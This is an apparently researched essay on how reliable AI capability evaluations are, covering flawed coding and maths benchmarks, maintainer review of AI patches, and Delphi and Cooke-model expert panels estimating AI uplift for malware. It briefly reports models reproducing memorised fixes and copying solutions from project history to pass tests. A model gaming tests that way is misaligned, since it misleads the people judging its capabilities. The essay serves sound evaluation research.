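Eighteen months later, OpenAI reviewed the benchmark again for *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a further team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for a task about drawing diagrams of code imported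 a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a solution that did everything asked but named the function differently would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't request. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

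The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those a strong model often failed. Faulty tasks are bound to be overrepresented in such a sample. The 82 tasks found faulty make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true rate could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. The selection also affected which faults OpenAI could find. Tests that accept wrong answers let models pass, so few of them will appear among the tasks that models often fail.

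Even 82 is surprisingly many after such strict screening. If 1,200 of the original 1,699 tasks had flaws and each reviewer independently missed a given flaw 20% of the time, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time, and about 10 flawed tasks would survive. Either individual reviewers missed far more than 20%, or they tended to miss the same flaws. The second is plausible because all three read the same description and tests, and a requirement for a certain function name looks harmless until somebody writes a solution that uses another. The developers were also not necessarily experts in the projects, although OpenAI gave them time to learn the code.

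OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the tasks in training. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of which software version introduced it. OpenAI then probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Reviewers can't detect this problem by reading a task, because it depends on what the model was trained on.

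OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a critic published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems that relied partly on analysis by the language model Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task's tests dated from before the developers fixed a bug that made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail.

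In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work through. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate excludes any faults the filter missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some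 models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

OpenAI attributes the faults in both coding benchmarks to how they were built. Programmers wrote the issues for colleagues who could ask questions, and they wrote the tests to check one particular change. That explanation doesn't apply to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, because mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems specifically for the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time it published a corrected version in June, after a human review, the figure had risen to 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The hardest tier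 had a similar error rate, with 19 faulty problems out of 50.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores were all higher on the corrected version, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. The faulty version would therefore have worked nearly as well for a buyer choosing between models, but it would have been poor evidence for a developer who wanted to show that a model *couldn't* do something. Answer keys that reject correct answers make a model look less capable than it is, which can make an unsafe model look safe in a test of a dangerous capability.

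### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

A task can also be unrealistic even if its scoring is perfectly accurate. In practice, an open-source project's maintainers decide whether a change is good enough by reviewing it before merging it into the main code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how far the maintainers' standard differs from SWE-bench Verified's.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. An earlier METR comparison used 18 much larger tasks and a single model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. The choice of experts matters most here, and it was better in the later study.

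METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so they disagreed with the earlier decisions mostly over finishing touches. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

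On that adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below those from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR had asked them to overlook missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code.

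The maintainers' reasons for rejection show problems with both scoring and realism. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had passed faulty work. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests correctly identified these as working code, but real maintainers require more than that.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed a sample of changes that had *failed* the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also sampled ordinary failures from several models, including weak ones whose code was probably wrong, whereas OpenAI picked the tasks on which a strong model kept failing.

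How much a lack of realism matters depends on the target capability. Half of the passing code falls short if the target is contributing usefully to an open-source project, but most complaints about style are irrelevant to writing malware that works, because malware doesn't need a maintainer's approval.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

The simplest improvement is to have reviewers attempt the tasks before they rate them, using only what the model gets. A programmer whose working solution fails because of the name `get_annotation` will notice the fault at once. Cybench already has some evidence of this kind, because its solve times show that at least one human team solved each puzzle. Hard tasks take longer to attempt, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. But reviewers only need to attempt a sample to find out whether a set has a widespread fault.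 If 10% of the tasks are broken and the fault shows whenever someone attempts one, attempting 20 tasks at random will reveal at least one broken task 88% of the time.

Reviewers who attempt the tasks themselves are more likely to notice tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because a reviewer who passes has no reason to complain. To find lenient tests, someone has to submit deliberately wrong or incomplete work and see whether it passes. For a hacking puzzle, that means trying to get the flag without using the skill the puzzle is supposed to test.

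Analysts should also re-audit a benchmark as models improve. Suppose that 16 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible as written. Those tasks make up 16 of the 60 failures when the best model scores 40%, but 16 of the 20 failures when it scores 80%. At the higher score, most failures are due to flaws in the benchmark, yet a developer may be citing them as evidence of the model's limits. OpenAI began its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified after top scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, because it wanted to know why progress had slowed.

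Auditing only failures will mostly raise scores, because it corrects the mistakes that count against the model and leaves the ones in its favour. Auditors should also take a random sample of successes and read the record of how the model reached each answer, which could reveal, for example, that it copied the answer from a project's history.

AI systems can do much of the search for flawed tasks. Epoch's review started with AI flags, and OpenAI's agents ran tests and inspected code across hundreds of tasks. Human specialists should still make the final decision, because OpenAI's engineers reported lenient tests more than twice as often as its agents did. An analyst should also check the specialists. METR used 47 human-written changes to measure how often maintainers reject work that a project had accepted, and an analyst can similarly mix known good and known bad tasks into the set. If reviewers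 mark down a third of the good tasks, a poor rating is much weaker evidence that a task is flawed.

All these checks improve scoring more than realism. A penetration tester can point out that a puzzle has no security team watching the network, but the analyst can't tell from that comment how much a security team would reduce a model's chance of success. METR could measure the equivalent gap for software because maintainers could review the code. For malware, the analyst has to ask specialists to estimate it.

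## Running a Delphi panel on what a score means

Specialists can estimate how much a Cybench score should change a crime group's chances of success. If they settle the figure in a meeting, the group may simply endorse one confident person's estimate. Analysts use a Delphi panel to avoid this, because its members answer separately and anonymously.

### From RAND's questionnaires to the IDEA protocol

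Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method around 1950. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that its purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts through a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback between them. Khodyakov (2023) lists four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants and a statistical summary of the group's answer.

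Early panels put the burden of explanation on dissenters. Helmer-Hirschberg (the Helmer of the 1963 paper) describes a version with four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967). The organisers invited only members whose answers lay outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider them. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that opinions converged markedly over the rounds in most of RAND's experiments. Members may have learned from each other, or they may have moved towards the middle because it was less work than writing a defence.

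The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that doesn't aim for consensus. Members talk between rounds, but only to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning. If they still disagree afterwards, the analyst combines their estimates mathematically. The discussion makes the panel less anonymous, since members can hear who is arguing for what, but it lets the analyst find out when two members have been answering different questions.

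For a capability proxy, an analyst could run the panel like this:

1. **Write the question.** It should include every detail fixed in the written claim. Two people outside the panel should read it and explain in their own words what it asks.
2. **Collect private estimates.** Each member gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the first two. They also write down their reasons.
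3. **Circulate the answers.** Members see every estimate and every reason, without names. If they see only an average, they know which way to move but not why.
4. **Discuss.** A moderator with no stake in the answer asks what members took the question to mean and what evidence they relied on.
5. **Collect private revisions.** Members who change their estimates say what changed their minds.
6. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the final estimates and publishes both rounds.

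The percentage in step 2 matters because people mean different things by "plausible". Suppose one member gives a best guess of 40% and a range of 30% to 50%, and is 60% sure of the range. Another gives the same figures but is 90% sure. A simple way to put both ranges at 90% is to stretch the first member's by 90/60, which makes it 25% to 55%.

### Five people and five puzzles

Murray and colleagues ran the pilot for the malware step as a two-hour online workshop. They invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two of those couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. Conversations after the workshop confirmed that two of the seven had misread the question, so the researchers excluded them, which left five complete sets of estimates.

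The researchers split the specialists into two groups, because some people's opinions tend to get lost in groups of more than five. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Both groups worked through the same five Cybench tasks from easiest to hardest. For each task, members estimated the crime group's chance of creating working malware with a model that could solve that task but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They could assume that the criminals had already got past the model's safeguards and the phishing step. The researchers gave everyone the forecasters' figure of 25% for a crime group without a model.

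These are the averages of the final estimates from the five people who answered everything:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (3 people) | Group B (2 people) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
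| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

From these and the surrounding uncertainty, Murray and colleagues concluded that models from early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve essentially all the Cybench tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The second range is now the more important one. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60% by autumn 2025. Developers have released several stronger models in the year since, and a model that saturates Cybench falls in the range where the panel's estimates were furthest apart.

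Some features of the workshop probably biased the estimates. Participants said that working from easy tasks to hard ones inclined them to raise their estimate each time. The 25% figure was also an anchor. For the easiest task, every final estimate lay between 25.5% and 30%, so if the forecasters were badly wrong, the panel probably was too. A language model helped write the task descriptions, although one of Cybench's creators checked them. One of the study's authors was also on the panel.

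The third task, Unbreakable, also shows that solve time can be a misleading measure of difficulty. It took people almost three times as long as Network Tools, yet the average estimate for it was slightly lower. One panellist explained that it was more tedious and needed less creativity, so a model that could solve it wouldn't necessarily be much use for anything else.

### Why 48% describes nobody's opinion

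The raw estimates for the fourth task, in which the solver has to break out of a restricted Python program, show what the discussion did:

| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The distance between the highest and lowest estimates fell from 20 points to 5 in group A and from 3 to 0 in group B, so an organiser watching either group would have seen a panel reaching agreement. But over the same five minutes, the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25, mostly because Expert 3 moved 15 points towards the rest of group A.

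The mean of the five final estimates is 48%, and no estimate is within six points of it. A mean is a sensible summary when people are estimating the same thing with some random error, because the errors partly cancel. Here the estimates form two clusters, each with a reason behind it, so the mean falls between them.

The median is no better. In a divided panel it falls inside whichever cluster is larger, although analysts often prefer it because one extreme answer can't move it far. The median rose from 40% to 55% when Expert 3 changed position. If Expert 3 had instead been assigned to group B and had ended up at 33% with the others, the median would have been 22 points lower, at 33%, while the mean would have been only 4 points lower, at 44%.

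The best summary gives the split (three people said 55% to 60% and two said 33%) and each side's arguments. The split matters for the decision because, under the illustrative claim about malware, a success rate of 35% counted as dangerous. Three of the five specialists put this model well above that level and two put it just below, but a report that gave only the mean would place it comfortably above. If a risk model can take only one number here, the analyst can run it twice, with 58% and with 33%, and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, nobody has to resolve the disagreement.

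### What the two groups disagreed about

Members of group A argued that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so they would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard technical problems. They also thought the harder tasks came close to the complications of real malware. Members of group B replied that each puzzle is isolated, while real malware development involves many problems that affect each other. They added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work.

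Both groups could accept that criminals lack skill and that puzzles are tidier than real work, and still disagree about why attempts to deploy malware fail. At a 25% success rate, 75 of every 100 attempts fail. If 35 of those fail because the code doesn't work, and all 35 would succeed once a model fixed it, the success rate would rise to 60%, about what group A said. If only 8 fail because of bad code and the rest because security software catches the malware, the rate would rise to 33%, which is group B's answer. The specialists never had to say which of these they believed, and asking them would probably have been more informative than a sixth puzzle.

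Their written reasons also suggest that they weren't all judging the same thing. A member of group A wrote that the fourth task "pattern-matches as very impressive to me" but admitted to not understanding every stage of it. A member of group B wrote that the discussion gave them reason to think less about how hard the fifth task was and more about whether it represented a real network. This was a reasonable change in what they were estimating, but nobody in group A heard the argument for it.

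Murray and colleagues call the distance between what an evaluation measures and the real-world conclusion drawn from it the *inference gap*. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risks may come from not knowing which measurements are meaningful, rather than from having too few. If so, adding more capture-the-flag tasks won't help. They recommend measuring uplift directly, combining methods whose weaknesses are independent, and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is valid.

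The pilot can't show whether the discussions caused the split or the two groups already disagreed. On the first task, before any discussion, group A's estimates ran from 27% to 35%. Two members of group B said 25% and 25.5%, and a third, who later left, said 75% and then dropped to 30%. Group B's remaining members may therefore have been more sceptical from the start, but five people are too few to tell.

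Still, the researchers saw the problem only because they had a second group. If all five had been in one group, they might well have settled on one line of argument, and the researchers would have reported a narrow spread around a single number. An analyst with ten specialists should therefore run two panels of five that don't communicate until both have finished. This takes no more of the specialists' time, and it shows whether the consensus depends on who is on the panel.

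### A bigger questionnaire

SaferAI, the organisation behind the pilot, ran a more thorough panel for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers had broken down a ransomware attack on a small company into ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups, the chance of success at each step and the damage. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of model capability, so a full set had 50 estimates, each with a range and a stated confidence. They made a first set in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), and then gave a second set.

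This took weeks or months and was evidently hard to do carefully. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of capability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities varied more as the tasks got harder. Their estimates of probabilities may have varied less partly because a probability can't go above 100%.

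The researchers also checked whether each expert expressed more doubt, by giving a wider range, when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. The low correlations are a useful warning that some experts' ranges mean little. But the correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because an expert who confidently disagreed with the group and was right would score badly.

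The study's best idea was to keep each expert's estimates together. In each run of the simulation, a computer picked one expert at random and used that person's estimates for every factor. Averaging the experts' estimates for each factor first can badly distort the total. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 60% chance of success while another gives each step 30%. The whole attack then succeeds 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time by the first expert's estimates and 0.3⁵ = 0.2% by the second's, for an average of 4.0%. Averaging first gives each step a 45% chance, so the attack succeeds 0.45⁵ = 1.8% of the time. This cuts the estimate by more than half and hides that one expert thinks the attack is over thirty times as likely to succeed as the other does.

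Despite all this work, the researchers recommend against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

### Panels made of language models

Nine experts needed months for one scenario, and SaferAI had nine scenarios to cover, so it also wrote descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was much larger, in places more than ten times as large.

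The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because the people and the models started from the same baselines. If both adjust a baseline only modestly, their estimates will be close whether or not the adjustments are right.

Researchers later repeated the Cybench pilot with panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, giving them the task descriptions and the 25% baseline. Across the five tasks, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1's estimates were higher and differed from group A's by 12.8 points. When the researchers replaced each panel's five invented specialists with five identical forecasters, the results changed by only about 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 2 for Opus 4.1, so each panel was mostly one model answering five times.

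There is a standard way to express how much such agreement is worth. If *n* judges make errors that correlate with each other by *r* on average, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which makes them worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including ones from different providers.

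Both studies used questions with known answers. Nobody can calculate *r* for the malware step, because that requires knowing which estimates are wrong. The same is true of human panels. Specialists who attended the same conferences and read the same incident reports will share some errors, and their agreement doesn't show how many.

Simulated experts can also abandon a correct answer between rounds. When researchers reran the ransomware scenario, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The researchers meant to ask about the payment among victims who pay, but their wording was ambiguous. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth expert on the Opus 4.1 panel read the question as intended and first answered $575,000. After a summary showed a mean of $254,000, it cut its answer to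 $275,000, saying it had been "an outlier on the high side". The fifth expert on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed up two quantities. Once the researchers reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

Consensus among models also doesn't predict consensus among people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and built a matching group of language models for each, starting every model from one participant's original answer. In the fairer comparisons, the model groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Agreement among the models didn't track whether the group had the right answer.

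A panel of models is much more useful as a rehearsal for the human panel than as a second panel, and it shouldn't be counted as one. Running the question past simulated experts costs a few dollars, and if four of them misread it, some of the human specialists probably will too. The analyst can then fix the wording before asking the specialists for months of their time.

### Sackman's critique

The most severe attack on the Delphi method came from inside RAND. Sackman's report *Delphi Assessment* (1974), later a book, *Delphi Critique* (1975), examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He accused the method's users of accepting snap judgements on complex issues, asking vague questions and choosing "experts" by no consistent rule. He said the experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's, and called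 the resulting agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also asked whether it was misleading to publish only the middle half of the answers, and whether readers should see the full spread and the first round. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established that it worked.

Sackman's critique drew angry replies. OBrien, an education researcher, recounts that Helmer called it a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and that a journal devoted a whole issue to responses. Twiss, a calmer critic, held that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely, partly because RAND itself had published them. Sackman had conceded part of this, writing that he had suggested but not proven that most Delphi results were unreliable.

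RAND did have some experimental evidence in Delphi's favour. Dalkey and Brown, in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, reported that systematic procedures had shown "distinct advantages" in a long series of experiments. But almanac questions have answers that someone can look up, and skill at estimating them may not carry over to malware. A later review, *Delphi* (1991), pointed out that laboratory panels differ from the original concept in important ways, such as their members' expertise. These differences weaken the laboratory evidence for and against Delphi equally.

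Sackman's central objection to Delphi was that its forecasts remain suspect as long as nobody links them to outcomes that others can verify. This objection holds for dangerous capabilities, and the problem can't be fixed, because the panel is held precisely because those outcomes are missing. Sackman preferred rigorous questionnaires designed by people trained in psychological measurement. These would certainly have caught some of the misreadings in the SaferAI studies, but even a flawless questionnaire about malware would collect opinions that nobody can check. The most an analyst can do is test the same experts on related questions whose answers can be checked, and perhaps give more weight to those who do well.

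His charge of group suggestion is harder to settle. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts, and they say the method reduces conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity probably does reduce the influence of status, because nobody can defer to a senior colleague without knowing which answer that colleague gave. It does much less to reduce conformity, since a member who sees eight answers near 30% can move towards them without knowing who gave them.

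Panel members should have to explain their revisions, because a member who moves towards the group and cites a new fact has probably learned something, while one who cites nothing may only be tired of disagreeing. The Cybench pilot's published table gives one column of reasons for each pair of estimates and doesn't explain the changes separately, so readers can't tell which happened when Expert 3 went from 40% to 55%.

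Adding more members doesn't remove the problem either. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, is fairly narrow because so many people answered. It indicates how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, but not how far all such experts might be from the truth. The researchers themselves describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

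### Asking a company's own staff

An AI company can get an answer much faster by polling its employees, for example by asking 20 of its researchers whether a new model could replace a junior colleague. They have an advantage over the Cybench panel because they may have worked with the model for weeks, whereas the panellists had a few minutes with a description of a hypothetical model's abilities. If the target capability is doing the company's own research, the employees have also watched the model attempt it.

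A poll of this kind is only the first round of a Delphi. Respondents will read "replace" differently. Some will imagine a colleague who needs a weekly meeting, and others one who needs help every hour. The company will therefore want to ask follow-up questions, and its choice of whom to ask can change the result. Suppose 5 of the 20 respondents answer yes and 15 answer no, but 2 people on each side misunderstood the question. If managers talk only to those who said yes, the yes count falls from 5 to 3. If they talk to everyone, 2 people switch in each direction and the count stays at 5. Following up on only the alarming answers can lower the count but never raise it, even when everyone is honest.

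The employees also have an interest in the answer. They may own shares in the company, and a high count could delay a release they have worked on for months. Someone who is proud of the model or worried about it could be biased the other way, so an analyst can't simply correct the count upwards. Anonymity protects respondents from their managers but doesn't remove their financial interest.

A company could deal with most of this at modest cost. It could give outside researchers the same weeks of access, have an outside moderator question every respondent, and publish the counts from before and after the follow-up. It should also ask for probabilities instead of a yes or no. If twenty people each think there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would all answer no, and the company would report a unanimous result.

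## Testing the experts against outcomes that can be observed

Nobody can check a panel's estimate for the malware step, but an analyst can test the panel's members on related questions with known answers. If the three specialists who put the crime group's chances near 58% are badly overconfident on those questions, and the two who said 33% are not, the analyst has a reason to lean towards 33%. The strength of that reason depends on whether skill at the checkable questions carries over to the uncheckable one.

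### Cooke's classical model

The best-developed procedure is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets. Each expert answers both the target questions and a set of calibration questions, or *seeds*, whose true values the analyst knows or will learn during the study (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018). Seeds should come from the experts' own field. Possible seeds for the malware panel are what share of one security firm's cases last year began with a phishing email, and how many of ten professional testers got a sample program past a given antivirus product in an unpublished exercise.

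For each question, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first value, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance for the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is right about their uncertainty, the truth will fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

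The *calibration score* measures how well the outcomes fit those proportions. If *N* is the number of seeds, *s*ₖ the share of true values that fell in interval *k*, and *p*ₖ the share that should have, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. *T* is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here are three invented experts with ten seeds each:

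| Expert | True values in each interval | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised twice | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Never surprised | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| Surprised seven times | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 21.13 | 0.0001 |

For the first expert, *T* is 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889) = 0.89. This gives the highest score possible with ten seeds, because each interval must contain a whole number of seeds. The expert who was never surprised scores a little lower, since 90% confidence ranges should miss about one time in ten. The last expert claimed 90% confidence each time and missed seven times out of ten.

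Experts could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score* that is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the fraction of the extended range taken up by an expert's interval *k*, the information score is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), averaged over the seeds. On a question where the extended range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 25, 40 and 55 scores 0.80, while one who answers 15, 40 and 70 scores 0.30.

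An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the expert who was surprised twice has an information score of 0.30, the product is 0.83 × 0.30 = 0.25. If the expert who was surprised seven times has an information score of 0.80, the product is 0.0001 × 0.80 = 0.00008, so the first expert gets about 3,000 times as much weight. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. The analyst also drops everyone below a cut-off, choosing the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

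Most experts do poorly on such tests. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) gathered 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 passed at the conventional 5% level. Most panels had one or two experts who passed, but an analyst who chose by reputation could not have known which ones.

### Too few seeds, or too many of the same kind

Five seed questions are too few to tell good experts from bad ones, and ten are only just enough. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The expert scored below 0.05 in 36% of trials with five seed questions and 54% with ten. Even with ten, the overconfident expert beat a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time.

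The weights can also change a lot when a single seed is removed. In a study of how pollutants spread through the air, which had 23 seeds, one expert received 77% of the weight. Removing one seed could raise that to 100% or cut it to 41%, depending on the seed. An analyst should therefore leave out each seed in turn and report how much the panel's answer changes.

Adding seeds helps only if they differ from one another. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, looked at a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seeds were the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An expert who failed to foresee a worldwide surge in violence would get all eight wrong through a single mistake. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. In two similar studies, 18 seeds were equivalent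 to about 13 and 20 to about 11. These estimates depend heavily on how one models the relationship between the seeds, but treating them as independent clearly overstates how much evidence they provide. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

An analyst of AI could easily make this mistake. Ten seeds about the next model's scores on ten benchmarks are close to being one question, because an unexpectedly strong model will beat the forecasts on most of them. Calleo offers a statistical correction, but it didn't make the combined forecasts any more accurate in the simulations, and choosing more varied seeds is simpler.

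### Whether skill carries over to the target

The most serious objection to the classical model is that experts who do well on the seeds may do no better than anyone else on the target. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an early comparison favouring Cooke's weights tested them with the same formula and seeds that had produced them. This gave the method a built-in advantage and left open whether it worked for any other quantity.

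Later tests removed part of that advantage by splitting the seeds. With ten seeds, researchers calculate the weights from eight and score the combined forecast on the other two, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of their 49 studies. The improvement came entirely from narrower ranges; average calibration was worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a dangerous model might reasonably prefer equal weights.

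Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that every imaginary expert was a mixture of several real ones. If luck explained the differences, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have an average calibration above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions. Twenty did, so some people are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

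Both tests show that skill on some seed questions carries over to others in the same study, but neither involves the target. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, accept that a true test is rarely possible, because experts are needed only when nobody can observe the answer.

The transfer is more plausible for some targets than for others. The toxicity of a new chemical in humans is a good target for the classical model because toxicologists can start from the chemical's effects in animals. Colson and Cooke also report a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The malware step is a less promising target because it depends on what criminals do and how defenders respond.

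The best seed questions for a capability proxy would be about measurements of how much AI improved what people could do, since that is closest to what the proxy is meant to represent. Few such measurements exist, but specialists forecast the results of one of them beforehand.

### The Active Site trial

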